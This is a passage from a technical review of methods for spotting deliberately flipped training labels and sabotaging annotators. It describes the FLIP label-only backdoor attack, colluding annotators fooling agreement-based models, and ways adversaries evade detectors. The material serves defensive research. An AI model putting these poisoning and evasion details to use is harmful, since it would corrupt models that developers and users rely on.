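L = −log(probability of the recorded label)

If the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 2% on the clear cat, the loss for a "dog" label is 3.9. If it gives "dog" 98% on the clear dog, the loss is 0.02. On the blurry photograph, which 40% of honest annotators label "dog", a perfectly calibrated classifier would give "dog" 40%, and the loss would be 0.92 whether the label was honest or flipped. Better training can't remove this overlap, because 40% is already the correct probability.

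*Task-Agnostic Noisy Label Detection via Standardized Loss Aggregation* (Park and Park, 2026) makes the loss more stable by repeatedly training on part of the data and scoring the rest. In tests on photographs of the retina, the paper describes the labels with high scores as "potentially ambiguous or mislabeled cases". Because ambiguous cases can also have a high loss, a high loss can't establish that someone flipped a label.

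Confident learning, which *Confident Learning* (2019) introduced, applies the class-specific thresholds described earlier to a classifier's probabilities. For class k, the threshold is:

t(k) = average probability of k, over the items labelled k

For each item, the method selects the most probable class among those whose probability exceeds their threshold as the item's confident class. The item counts as an error if this class differs from its recorded label. The method counts items in a table with a row for each recorded label and a column for each confident class, then rescales the table to match the number of items with each label. This gives an estimate of how many labels are wrong in each class. One version then marks that many labels in each class, starting with those to which the model assigns the lowest probability.

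The thresholds keep some ambiguous items from being counted as errors, but they work least well in the classes with the most ambiguity. If the model averages 90% for "cat" on photographs labelled "cat", the blurry photograph's 60% is below the threshold, so its "dog" label doesn't count as an error. But if many of the photographs labelled "cat" are blurry, the average might drop below 60%, and the honest "dog" label would then count as an error.

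Confident learning is also a poor guide to which items people find ambiguous. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) compared the errors that confident learning found in CIFAR-10 with the human labels in CIFAR-10H, and they did not match the errors that people recognised.

### Flips that plant a hidden behaviour

Dey and Islam tested these detectors against a backdoor, a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. The trigger was a faint wave pattern laid over a photograph. A successful attack could, for example, make the model classify trucks with the pattern as deer while still recognising ordinary trucks.

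The attack, called FLIP, changes only labels. The attacker first trains models on a copy of the dataset in which some images carry the pattern and a wrong label, and records how those models change during training. The attacker then searches for labels for the original images that would make a new model change in similar ways, and relabels the images for which the search most strongly favours a wrong class.

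Dey and Islam flipped 1,500 (3%) of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels in this way. The trained model then classified 99.7% of trucks with the pattern as deer, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 92.6% to 89.5%. They also attacked three other pairs, dog to cat, cat to dog, and car to truck. The attack doesn't force all flips into one class, but most of them ended up in one. In the dog-to-cat attack, 1,416 of the 1,500 flips were on photographs of dogs, and 1,499 of the new labels were "cat".

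Many earlier defences look for flips in the features of a model that has already trained on the suspect labels. Dey and Islam kept each detector the same and changed only the source of the features. On the dog-to-cat flips, the neighbour test had an AUROC of 0.546 with features from the poisoned model, barely better than chance. Its AUROC was 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public network that learned from web images without labels. DINOv2 was frozen, meaning it did no further training on the suspect data.

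Features from a model trained on the poisoned labels fail to expose the flips because training adjusts the model until its outputs fit those labels. Fitting a dog labelled "cat" moves that dog's features towards those of the cats. By the end of training, the mislabelled dogs' nearest neighbours are cats, so their labels look normal.

Dey and Islam ruled out another possible explanation, that features from this kind of model are unsuited to the task. When they trained the same model on the original labels, the AUROC rose to 0.995. A defender couldn't do this, since anyone with the original labels wouldn't need a detector.

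The AUPRC figures, for which random scoring would give about 0.03, show the same pattern.

| Detector and attack | Poisoned features | Frozen features | Features from original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours, truck to deer | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Neighbours, dog to cat | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| Class averages, truck to deer | 0.27 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Class averages, dog to cat | 0.04 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

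Flipped images distort the average of the class they join, so the class-average figures are for a version that drops the 20% of images furthest from each average and then recalculates it.

These results are a reason for caution about methods such as *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026), which takes features from a network trained on the noisy labels and tries to clean those features before looking for outliers. This may work well for scattered mistakes, but the effect of 1,500 flips in the same direction is much harder to remove.

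Frozen features work less well on kinds of images that the network was not trained on. DINOv2 can already classify CIFAR-10 images with 96.3% accuracy by comparing them with their neighbours, but Dey and Islam did not test it on less familiar material such as medical scans. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* tests a similar neighbour method that uses a pre-trained network. On everyday photographs with human labels, that method had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, with a maximum of 100) of 79, close to the best method's 81. On photographs of skin lesions with 40% of labels artificially changed, it scored 51, and the best method scored 75.

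### The price in clean data

A detector that finds most flips can still be too expensive if it also throws out large amounts of good data. Dey and Islam therefore counted how many correctly labelled images each method would delete in order to catch 90% of the flips:

| Method | Truck to deer | Dog to cat |
|---|---|---|
| Class averages, frozen features | 69 | 2,082 |
| Training loss of the poisoned model | 14,382 | 29,393 |
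| SPECTRE | 8,555 | Never reaches 90% |
| Activation clustering | 8,630 | 23,617 |
| Spectral signatures | 11,145 | Never reaches 90% |

The last three are published defences that search each labelled class separately for unusual groups or directions in the poisoned model's features. Training loss did especially badly on dogs and cats, where catching 90% of the flips would mean discarding more than half of the clean data.

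The class-average test deleted by far the fewest unflipped images per flip removed, but that number rose thirtyfold from the truck-to-deer attack to the dog-to-cat attack. About 95% of the images it deleted in the truck-to-deer attack were flips, compared with 39% in the dog-to-cat attack, although the number of flips was the same. The test did worse on the dog-to-cat attack because many dogs look like cats, whereas trucks look nothing like deer. Even a model trained on the original labels classified 6.1% of dogs with the pattern as cats, but only 0.1% of trucks as deer.

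Dey and Islam also found 265 dog images for which at least half of the nearest neighbours were cats. On these images, the neighbour test would rate a correct "dog" label as at least as suspicious as a false "cat" label. There were no truck images for which at least half of the nearest neighbours were deer.

This measures overlap between classes of images, not disagreement between people. Dey and Islam treated CIFAR-10's original labels as correct and did not ask annotators about any image. Overlap and disagreement are probably related, since people who labelled CIFAR-10H also confused cats with dogs, but a network can rate an image as unusual even when it is obvious to a person. Real annotators would also make mistakes, including careless ones on clear images, which would score just like flips. The 69 and 2,082 are therefore probably underestimates for a dataset that people have just labelled.

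A defender also couldn't choose to reproduce these figures, because finding the cut-off that catches exactly 90% of flips requires knowing which labels are flips. A usable rule for the neighbour test is to delete every image whose label differs from those of more than half its neighbours. This caught 91.3% of the truck-to-deer flips but only 67.7% of the dog-to-cat ones. Setting the cut-off from the shape of the score distribution instead caught 95.7% of the dog-to-cat flips, but it deleted 5,917 images, about three-quarters of them clean, compared with 2,728 under the first rule.

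### Where SPECTRE spends its budget

The FLIP paper recommended SPECTRE as a defence, so Dey and Islam checked that their own version of it worked before making any comparisons. On truck to deer, it reduced the attack's success rate to about 1%, in line with the published result.

SPECTRE had looked much worse in an early test on images of dogs and cats. Dey and Islam removed the 2,728 images with the highest scores in the whole dataset, which caught only 23.3% of the flips. When they removed the same number entirely from images labelled "cat", they caught 80.5%.

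The scores had not changed. SPECTRE estimates normal variation separately for each labelled class, then scores each image against its own class, so a score of 5 among the "cats" is not comparable to a score of 5 among the "ships". In the first test, SPECTRE made 2,372 of its 2,728 deletions in classes that contained almost no flips, because scores there were higher. Nearly all of the remaining 356 deletions were flips, so SPECTRE had ranked the "cats" well but had few deletions left for them.

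However, a defender wouldn't know to concentrate on "cat". The practical alternative is to delete the same share of every class, and at 20% that is 10,000 images, or about 1,000 from each of the ten classes. If the defender knew which class to search, SPECTRE would catch 82.8% of the flips while also removing 1,739 clean images, which is roughly competitive with the class-average test.

### Does a better detector give a safer model?

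Dey and Islam deleted the suspicious images, retrained the model and measured how often the trigger still worked. The class-average test gave these results:

| Attack | Source images with at least half their neighbours in the target class | AUPRC | Attack success before deletion | Attack success after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | 0 | 0.98 | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| Car to truck | 72 | 0.79 | 99.4% | 24.6% |
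| Cat to dog | 82 | 0.79 | 94.4% | 24.4% |
| Dog to cat | 265 | 0.73 | 94.7% | 24.3% |

When the classes didn't overlap, deletion removed the backdoor and restored accuracy on ordinary images to 92.2%. When they did, about a quarter of the attacks still succeeded. More overlap made the flips harder to detect but, at least among these three pairs, did not make the retrained model worse. Only one pair had no overlap, so the comparison with it needs repeating. Even after SPECTRE deleted 10,000 images, 51.3% of dog-to-cat attacks still worked.

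It would be natural to choose a detector by its AUROC, but on dog to cat this would have picked the wrong one. Each detector here deleted the same number of images:

| Detector | AUROC | AUPRC | Attack success after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 0.967 | 0.35 | 53.6% |
| Confident learning | 0.959 | 0.35 | 67.3% |
| Class averages | 0.951 | 0.73 | 25.7% |

AUROC measures how well a detector sorts labels across the whole ranking, but with a limit of 2,728 deletions, only the top 5.5% can be deleted. The class-average test put many more flips there, although it did slightly worse further down. AUPRC gives more weight to the top of the ranking, and the best detector in this case had the highest AUPRC.

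AUPRC doesn't reliably predict how well deletion stops the attack. On truck to deer, the neighbour test and confident learning had similar AUPRCs of 0.61 and 0.58, but after deletion the attack succeeded 8.6% of the time with one and 51.3% with the other. Some flips probably contribute more to the backdoor than others, and AUPRC doesn't take that into account. Dey and Islam also point to much smaller reversals, such as a success rate of 25.7% for a detector with a better AUPRC and 23.0% for one with a worse score. Those could be chance, since the rate varied by about 2.5 percentage points between training runs on that pair.

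The study used one dataset, one type of model and one working trigger. The attacker also did not try to avoid detection, and an attacker who targets the class-average test can get nearly every flip past it.

### Artificial flips and real disagreement

Most tests of these detectors start with labels that the researchers treat as correct, then add artificial errors. Paudice and colleagues did this, as did Dey and Islam. Chang, Dost and colleagues (2023) also did it in *Poison is Not Traceless*, though their detector judges whole datasets instead of single labels. *An Adaptive Data-Cleaning Framework for Noisy-Label Detection* (2026) reports finding at least 98% of wrong labels in a set of photographs with 40% noise, but these labels were changed at random to any other class, which usually produces obvious mistakes.

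A benchmark from October 2025 by Pickler and colleagues covers both artificial and real errors. Each detector marks as many labels as there are wrong ones in the dataset, and its score is the share of wrong labels that it misses. The best all-round method averages the model's predicted probabilities over the whole of training, then calculates

log(average probability of the strongest other class) − log(average probability of the recorded label)

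Averaging helps because a network tends to learn correct labels first and memorise wrong ones later, so its final predictions can hide a mistake that was visible earlier. These are the shares of wrong labels missed:

| Wrong labels | Share of dataset | Final loss | Confident learning | Averaged probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, changed to any class | 20% | 9% | 9% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, changed to any class | 50% | 9% | 9% | 6% |
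| CIFAR-10, each class changed to one other | 20% | 13% | 33% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10N, majority of three workers | 9% | 34% | 37% | 23% |
| CIFAR-10N, a wrong answer if any worker gave one | 40% | 16% | 17% | 13% |
| Clothing1M | 38% | 32% | 38% | 28% |
| Food-101N | 19% | 44% | 45% | 35% |

Only the two CIFAR-10N rows contain mistakes by annotators. The wrong labels in Clothing1M and Food-101N come from automatic collection on the web. Human errors seem harder to find than random ones, though the rows aren't perfectly comparable because rare errors are harder to find on this measure. With 40% of labels wrong, the best method missed 13% of the human errors, twice the share of random errors it missed with 50% of labels wrong.

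CIFAR-10N tests whether a detector can find wrong labels, but even a perfect score would not show that it can tell deliberate flips from honest errors. The errors in that dataset are presumably almost all honest. If a detector finds 87% of them and its user takes every marked label as evidence of sabotage, the user will accuse annotators who made honest errors.

Pickler and colleagues left out methods that use neighbours or frozen networks, so their ranking can't be compared directly with Dey and Islam's. Pickler and colleagues also found that most detectors did no better than chance on one class in Clothing1M, which had 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones. A model is unlikely to learn what a class looks like when eight out of nine of its examples belong to other classes.

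*On Revisiting Entropy* (May 2026) proposes a score for separating wrong labels from correct labels on difficult images. Entropy, which measures how spread out a model's predicted probabilities are, stays high during training for both, and the paper shows a mislabelled mole and a correctly labelled one with almost identical entropy curves. The score therefore counts entropy as positive when the model's top prediction matches the label and negative when it doesn't, then adds up the values over all rounds of training. The values for a correct label on a difficult image often start negative and turn positive as the model learns, while those for a wrong label tend to stay negative.

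This helps with an item that is hard to learn but has one right answer. It doesn't help with the blurry photograph, where the model may settle on "cat", so that an honest "dog" label gets negative values throughout. An appendix to the study distinguishes variability between observers, which often reflects real uncertainty, from label noise, which assumes that each item has one correct label, and places variability outside the study's scope. This distinction is a matter of definition, and no experiment tests whether the score can tell the two apart.

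Most of the study's tests used artificial errors, but others used CIFAR-100N, which contains human annotators' mistakes, and chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset. The X-ray labels being checked came from written medical reports, and the reference labels came from a majority vote of five radiologists. The F1 scores were 81 and 84, the best of any method tested. But the researchers first removed X-rays with uncertain labels, which probably included many of the cases on which experts would disagree. Even with artificial errors, the method sometimes marked many correct labels as suspect. When half of the labels on a set of prostate tissue images were wrong, it marked between 14% and 26% of the correct ones, depending on the class.

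Text datasets provide some evidence on human errors. *Annotation Error Detection* (2022) compared detectors on news articles in which annotators had marked names, and separated plain errors from inconsistencies. The detectors found plain errors more easily, and almost never found the hardest inconsistencies. Methods that rely on a model's predictions were better at finding plain errors, but some simpler methods, including a neighbour test, were sometimes better at finding inconsistencies.

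VariErr comes closest to the test a flip detector needs, because its annotators reviewed their own labels and separated mistakes from answers they still stood by. Weber-Genzel and colleagues had detectors rank 878 pairs of an item and a label, with the aim of putting the 129 mistakes identified by this review at the top. Methods that track a model's behaviour during training did much worse than people. GPT-4, which could read the sentences and judge whether a label made sense, did better but still fell short of people. However, the mistakes were honest, and none of the studies described here planted flips among real disagreements to test whether a detector could find them.

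## What does one annotator's record reveal?

Detectors that examine one label at a time don't take into account who supplied it. If the database identifies the annotator behind each label, an analyst can also examine each annotator's full record to see how often they deviated, on which items and in which direction.

### A table of errors for each annotator

Someone's errors are easy to count if the right answers are available, but with patient records the true answer may never be known. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, give a method for such records that estimates the answers and each observer's error rates at the same time.

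The model gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table whose entry A(k′, k) is the chance that the annotator answers k′ when the true label is k. The model assumes that this table is the same for every item and that annotators err independently of each other given the true label.

If the tables were known, Bayes' rule would give the probability of each true label on an item:

q(k) ∝ d(k) × A₁(first annotator's answer, k) × A₂(second annotator's answer, k) × …

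Here d(k) is the share of all items whose true label is k. If we knew the true labels, we could count to get the tables. Since we know neither, the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm starts with a rough guess at the labels, calculates the tables from it, uses the tables to improve the labels, and repeats the last two steps.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara label ten comments:

| Comments | Ann | Ben | Cara | Chance of being toxic, from votes | After one round |
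|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | toxic | toxic | toxic | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | toxic | toxic | harmless | 67% | 92% |
| 5 | harmless | harmless | harmless | 0% | 0% |

The initial guess at the probability that a comment is toxic is its share of "toxic" votes. That gives 2 + 3 × ⅔ = 4 toxic comments and 6 harmless ones. Cara labeled the three disputed comments "harmless", which counts as 3 × ⅔ = 2 errors out of 4, so her estimated error rate on toxic comments is 50%. Ann and Ben each labeled the same comments "toxic", which counts as 3 × ⅓ = 1 error out of 6, so each has an estimated error rate of 17% on harmless comments. The other estimated error rates are all zero.

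The next step uses these rates to recalculate the chance that a disputed comment is toxic. The weight for "toxic" is 0.4 × 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the weight for "harmless" is 0.6 × ⅙ × ⅙ × 1 = 0.017, so the chance rises from 67% to 92%. A second round puts Cara's estimated error rate on toxic comments at 58% and lowers the estimate for Ann and Ben on harmless ones to 4%. Further rounds bring these figures close to 60% and zero.

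Cara's finished table shows that she often calls toxic comments harmless and never does the reverse, which could matter to someone looking for sabotage. But this result depends on Ann and Ben having judged the comments independently. If they had agreed in advance to call three harmless comments toxic, the ten rows of labels would be identical and the model would still attribute the errors to Cara.

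When annotators do work independently, the Dawid–Skene method improves on majority vote. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) reports tests on labels from paid online workers. On a set of 108 items, majority vote got 21% wrong and Dawid–Skene 12%. On a set of 800, the figures were 10% and 7%. EM can settle on a poor solution if the initial guess is bad. As with agreement rates, the analyst must also assume that annotators are usually right.

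### Adding difficulty and guessing

Because a Dawid–Skene table is the same for every item, someone who happens to receive a difficult batch looks like a bad annotator. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, proposed a model called GLAD that takes difficulty into account. The chance of a correct label is

1 / (1 + exp(−αβ))

where α is the annotator's ability and β, which is always positive, is how easy the item is. An annotator with α = 2 is right 98% of the time on an item with β = 2 and 60% of the time on one with β = 0.2. As β approaches zero, everyone's chance approaches one half. A negative α describes someone who is wrong more often than right, as a determined saboteur would be.

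GLAD uses a single ability score for each person instead of a table, so it can't represent the fact that Cara's errors all go one way.

Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation (MACE) assumes that on each item an annotator either gives the correct label, with probability θ, or ignores the item and guesses according to personal habits (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025, *Balancing Quality and Variation*). Someone with θ = 0.8 who always guesses "harmless" will mislabel 20% of toxic comments and no harmless ones. Analysts rank annotators by θ, which represents their competence.

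MACE has no category for a person who knows the correct label and enters the opposite one. With two labels, it can't represent someone who is wrong on 60% of toxic comments and 60% of harmless ones, because a person who guesses without looking at the comment can't be wrong that often on both. The Dawid–Skene table can represent such a person, but it doesn't explain the behaviour.

### Deviations on easy items

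Most saboteurs would presumably be more careful than that. Suppose an annotator labels 400 easy items, on which honest people deviate 2% of the time, and 100 hard items, on which they deviate 40% of the time. The annotator flips 3% of the labels at random, or about 15 of the 500.

| Items | Deviations if honest | Deviations with flips | Honest standard deviation | Excess, in standard deviations |
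|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 easy | 8 | 19.5 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| 100 hard | 40 | 40.6 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| All 500 | 48 | 60.1 | 5.6 | 2.1 |

The flips are hard to distinguish from an honest annotator's bad luck across the whole record, but they more than double the number of deviations on the easy items. The hard items mostly add noise, as they do in the test of a whole dataset.

The difference matters most when the analyst tests many annotators and so needs a stricter threshold. With 200 annotators and the Bonferroni correction, an accusation based on easy items requires at least 20 deviations. This saboteur reaches that number about half the time, while a test of the total count would catch them only about one time in ten.

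Educational testing has a similar tool, the person-fit statistic, which measures how plausible someone's pattern of right and wrong answers is, rather than how high the score is. A pupil who solves the hardest problems on an exam but fails the simplest ones has an odd pattern, perhaps because of copying. A common version adds up the logarithm of the probability of each answer and compares the total with its expected value. Here, a deviation lowers the total by 3.9 on an easy item and 0.4 on a hard one, compared with an agreeing label. The saboteur's total is about 4.1 standard deviations below average, which is as far from average as the count on easy items alone.

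This only works if the probabilities describe a typical honest annotator. Test theory normally estimates each person's ability from the same answers, so the flips would lower the estimate. If GLAD lowers the saboteur's ability from 2 to about 1.5, it predicts deviations on 4.9% of easy items and 42.6% of hard ones. The actual rates are 4.9% and 40.6%. A difference of two labels per 100 hard items is far too small to notice, so the record looks like an honest but slightly less able annotator's.

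### Carelessness or intent?

Careless clicking produces the same excess on easy items. With two labels, half of random clicks match the label the person would have given anyway. Someone who clicks at random on 6% of items therefore changes 3% of labels, whether or not those labels already deviated. In a count of deviations, this looks identical to blindly flipping 3% of labels. Collecting more labels would not separate the two, so the analyst needs a different kind of evidence.

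The direction of the deviations can help distinguish sabotage from carelessness. Suppose the easy items are half toxic and half harmless, and 20 labels deviate. Random clicking should produce about ten errors in each direction. A saboteur who wants the model to tolerate abuse might produce 16 errors in which a toxic comment is labelled harmless. Random clicking would produce a split at least that lopsided in that direction only 0.6% of the time. However, some careless people favour one label, and some honest people are lenient, like the PluriHarms annotators described earlier, so either group could also produce a lopsided split.

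The topic of the deviations can be more telling. If a tenth of the easy items concern one company, about two of the 20 deviations should fall on them. Ten or more would fall there by chance in fewer than one in 100,000 records. The analyst should choose the topic before looking at the labels, because a search through thousands of possible topics will turn up clusters in honest records too. An honest annotator who used to work for the company may also deviate on these items because they know something the others don't.

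Carelessness should also show in the timing. Random clicks are likely to be fast and to come in runs, for example at the end of a long shift. Someone who flips labels on a particular topic has to read each item first. Wrong answers to easy questions are therefore more suspicious after a normal reading time than after a quick click, although a saboteur can click quickly too. Fleisig and colleagues recommend supplementing any score based on labels with information such as working times, past acceptance rates and test questions. One person can also be both careless and malicious, like the contractor Cox interviewed.

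With more than two labels, errors can reveal knowledge. Kurve, Miller and Kesidis (2013), in *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention, Task Difficulty*, give each worker a skill level and, separately, an intention that is either honest or adversarial. The chance P of being able to solve a task depends on the gap between the worker's skill and the task's difficulty. Anyone who can't solve it picks at random from the K possible answers. Someone who can solve it gives the right answer if honest, and a random wrong answer if adversarial. The chance of a correct answer is therefore

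honest: P + (1 − P)/K

adversarial: (1 − P)/K

With four possible answers and an easy task (P = 0.95), an honest worker is right 96% of the time and an adversary about 1%. On a task too hard for both, each can only guess and is right 25% of the time. An annotator who is right much less than 25% of the time must either know the answers or have badly misread the instructions.

That test detects people who sabotage nearly everything. An annotator who flips 3% of labels will still be right far more often than someone who guesses, so any evidence of intent has to come from the pattern of the few errors. Kurve and colleagues tested only the simple kind of adversary, but they also describe one who answers easy tasks correctly and sabotages only harder ones, which would remove the excess errors on easy items.

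### Why agreement among attackers is misleading

All three models treat agreement as a sign of quality. That makes sense if annotators work independently, since they are unlikely to make the same mistakes by chance. But two saboteurs who share their answers will agree on everything, including the flips.

The equations given earlier for three annotators show how much this can distort the results. Suppose an honest annotator is wrong on 20% of items, while two colluders submit identical labels that are wrong on 30%. The colluders always agree with each other and agree with the honest annotator 62% of the time. The equations then give both colluders an error rate of zero and the honest annotator an error rate of 38%. The colluders' estimated error rate would be zero for any real error rate below one half.

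Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023), in *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, observed this effect on four real datasets. They added artificial workers until those workers supplied half of all labels. When the artificial workers answered at random and independently, Dawid–Skene and GLAD remained accurate. When the artificial workers all gave the same random answer to each item, the accuracy of both methods and of majority voting fell sharply.

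Giving less weight to labels from very active workers helped, but the artificial workers had answered every item, which most real workers had not. This correction would have less effect on colluders who did a normal amount of work.

Another remedy is to treat people who tend to answer alike as a single group. In a method reviewed by Ibrahim and colleagues, each group has a collective opinion on an item, and the members' answers are noisy copies of it. An algorithm finds the groups from correlations between annotators, then combines the groups' opinions instead of treating each member's answer as independent. In simulations with 80 annotators in four groups, this was more accurate than ignoring the groups. Grouping also limits how much an attacker can gain by adding accomplices. But people who had the same training may also answer alike, so belonging to a group isn't evidence of malice.

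### Finding adversaries from the agreement matrix

Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, look for people whose agreement with others can't be explained by the Dawid–Skene model. If two honest annotators i and j follow the model, their agreement rate is

σ(i, j) = Σ d(k) × Aᵢ(k′, k) × Aⱼ(k′, k)

where the sum covers every true label k and every answer k′. With K possible labels, K² numbers per person determine all the agreement rates. For example, 50 honest annotators form 1,225 pairs, but with two labels their agreement rates depend on only four numbers per person. This leaves a regular structure in the matrix of agreement rates, which mathematicians call low rank. Colluders' agreement with each other doesn't have to fit that structure.

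The method first cleans up the observed matrix of agreement rates, then tries to express each annotator's column as a combination of a few others. An honest annotator's column should mostly be a combination of other honest annotators' columns. A clustering algorithm uses these relationships to divide the annotators into two groups. It can't tell which group is honest, so the analyst has to either assume the larger one is or know at least one trustworthy annotator.

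Traganitis and Giannakis assume that honest annotators do better than chance and err independently once the true label is fixed. For K possible labels, they require more than K² honest annotators with sufficiently different error tables, which means at least five people for two labels, ten for three and 101 for ten. The adversaries may collude in any way, but they can base their answers only on the items, without seeing the honest annotators' answers. This last assumption fails if an intruder can read the finished database.

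In simulations, 60 annotators each labelled about a fifth of 5,000 items, choosing from three labels. One kind of adversary gave the same wrong answer as their accomplices on a chosen share of the items and the correct answer on the rest. The method detected them almost perfectly, partly because honest annotators make some mistakes on the remaining items and these adversaries made none. A second kind also coordinated their wrong answers, but made ordinary mistakes on the remaining items to blend in. When 30% of annotators were adversaries of this second kind and they corrupted only a small share of items, the method put everyone in one group and missed the attack.

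In tests on six real datasets, artificial adversaries corrupted 50% or 90% of the items. The final labels were usually more accurate than those from competing methods, but such attacks are far cruder than flipping 3% of labels. Also, if some items are harder than others, honest annotators will tend to err on the same ones, so their errors won't be independent. An honest dissenting bloc, like the one described earlier, could also end up in the second cluster.

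### When most annotators are attackers

If most annotators are saboteurs, a method that relies on the largest group will accept their ratings. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) shows that some trusted ratings from the project's manager can solve this problem, even when the attackers know how the reliable annotators behave and coordinate perfectly.

They use a symmetry argument to explain why the manager's own ratings are necessary. Suppose 30% of raters are reliable. Another 30% could copy their behaviour exactly, except for shuffling which items get which ratings. The two groups would be equal in size, consistency and noise. No one could tell from the raters' data alone which group was reliable, but a manager who rated some of the items could see which group's ratings matched their own.

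Reliable raters roughly agree on which items are best, so they should form one large cluster. If a fraction α of raters is reliable, there can be no more than 1/α clusters of that size, and the manager can rate some items and check each cluster against those ratings. In practice, two raters may not have rated any of the same items, so the algorithm fills in the missing ratings by looking for a simple overall pattern. It then keeps the raters whose estimated preferences best match the manager's.

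Let β be the share of items to select as the best, and ε the acceptable loss in average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. The amount of work needed is proportional to

per rater: 1/(β α³ ε⁴)

for the manager: log(1/(αβε))/(β ε²)

when there are as many raters as items. Neither amount grows with the size of the dataset. But for α = 30%, β = 20% and ε = 0.1, the formulas give about 1.9 million ratings per rater and 2,600 for the manager, before an unknown constant factor. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the requirement for raters is probably higher than necessary, while the manager's is close to the minimum. The result is better read as proof that an attacking majority need not win than as a recipe for a labelling project.

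The method is also narrower than a flip detector, because it finds good items without having to identify the attackers. Reliable raters can be harsher or more lenient than the manager, but they must rank items in roughly the same order. Honest raters who rank items differently count as unreliable, and the guarantee doesn't preserve their views.

### Honest minorities in a spam filter

An annotator with a sincere minority opinion often deviates from the majority, does so on items the majority finds easy, and tends to deviate in one direction. The main objection to judging annotators by their records is that a method that looks for these patterns may remove the people whose disagreement was most worth recording.

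Fleisig and colleagues tested how often this happens with spam filters, which look for people who answer without doing the work. They needed datasets that still contained known spammers, and only two of the 22 they considered were suitable. In DICES-350, 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations for safety on a three-point scale, and earlier quality checks had identified 19 of them as spammers. The other was a survey in which 207 online workers answered 16 questions about their own experiences on a seven-point scale. It had 40 known spammers.

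They ranked annotators by MACE competence, by average Cohen's kappa with the other annotators, and by CrowdTruth's worker score, which is based on agreement but allows for ambiguous items. They then removed the lowest-ranked annotators one by one and compared the result with the known spammers.

Accuracy here means the share of people correctly classified as spammers or non-spammers, so removing nobody scores 85% on DICES-350 and 81% on the survey. On DICES-350, MACE and kappa beat that baseline only when they removed fewer than 10% of people, and they did best at 2% to 4%. Removing that few means at most five people, which leaves at least 14 of the 19 spammers in the data. On the survey, no filter beat removing nobody.

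Removing more people made the data less representative. On the survey, the average answers stayed close to those of the genuine annotators while the filters removed fewer than 5% of people, but diverged beyond that point. On DICES-350, CrowdTruth distorted the averages much sooner. The filters also generally reduced the variety of answers, and CrowdTruth reduced it the most.

The filters failed partly because they were designed to catch spammers who answer at random. Most spammers' answers were statistically similar to everyone else's, and the spammers who stood out usually repeated the same answer, which made them less random than honest people. Fleisig and colleagues confirmed the problem by testing the filters on artificial spammers. All three filters were good at finding those who answered at random. When the spammers always chose the most common answer, kappa and CrowdTruth failed on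 both datasets, because such spammers agree with the majority fairly often. MACE found them all on DICES-350 but failed on the survey.

A saboteur who wants a chatbot to tolerate dangerous requests could label everything "safe". If most conversations in the dataset are safe, this person may look more reliable than a careful reader with unusual opinions. The study doesn't measure how often that would happen, since its spammers were trying to save effort, not to damage a model. Some of them may also have been misclassified as spammers. But the study does show that low agreement is weak grounds for an accusation when people have different opinions.

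### Separate answers for separate groups

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) extends MACE by giving each item a separate correct label for each group of annotators, such as an age group, instead of one correct label for everyone. In the model, annotators give their own group's label when they are paying attention and otherwise guess, as in MACE. A person who disagrees with the majority but agrees with their own group therefore keeps a high competence score.

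One simulation had 150 annotators, 20% of them from a minority group, and 500 items with five labels each. Estimated annotator competence correlated with true competence at 0.81 for NUTMEG and 0.58 for MACE. NUTMEG also recovered most of the minority's opinions, while MACE and the older methods got more of them wrong as the groups disagreed more.

The drawback is that recovering a small group's opinions takes many labels per item. With 10% spam and disagreement on 20% of items, five labels per item were enough to recover 92% of the opinions of a group that made up 30% of annotators. For a group that made up 10%, even 15 would not have been enough.

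On real data, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's views on politeness better than models trained on other versions of the labels, but there was no significant difference for offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues think opinions about offensiveness in that dataset didn't vary systematically between demographic groups. In such cases, an honest dissenter would still look incompetent, because the other members of their group don't share their view.

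### Consistent with oneself

In *ARTICLE*, Dutta, Pandita and colleagues (2025) compare each annotator's labels with that person's other labels rather than with a group's. They show a language model ten comments that one person has labelled as offensive or not, then ask it to predict that person's labels on other comments. If the model predicts poorly, they consider the annotator inconsistent and remove them. One such annotator had marked "Can't wait to see you guys" as offensive and a crude sexual joke as inoffensive.

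They tried the method on 20,000 comments from social media and on 2,338 YouTube comments about US news channels. They scored predictions by F1 and used a cut-off of 0.45 for comparisons, which kept about 70% of annotators in the first dataset and 55% in the second. They then had the language model predict the majority opinion of Democrats, Republicans and independents. For Democrats, F1 was 0.70 on the first dataset and 0.62 on the second, compared with 0.67 and 0.45 after filtering with CrowdTruth.

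That comparison favours ARTICLE somewhat, because it keeps the annotators whose labels a language model can predict and then measures how well the same model predicts their groups' labels. Neither dataset identified real spammers, so the test can't show how many of the removed annotators were careless. Removing 30% to 45% of a workforce would probably exclude many honest people, given how often honest annotators contradict themselves in the studies described earlier. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't reliably separate justified disagreement from real inconsistency, and that it is less dependable for people who have labelled few items.

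Still, ARTICLE measures something different from agreement. Dutta and colleagues compared the half of annotators that each method rated less reliable. The groups identified by ARTICLE and CrowdTruth overlapped much less than those identified by versions of ARTICLE that used different language models. An annotator who does badly on both measures is probably a better candidate for investigation than one who does badly on only one.

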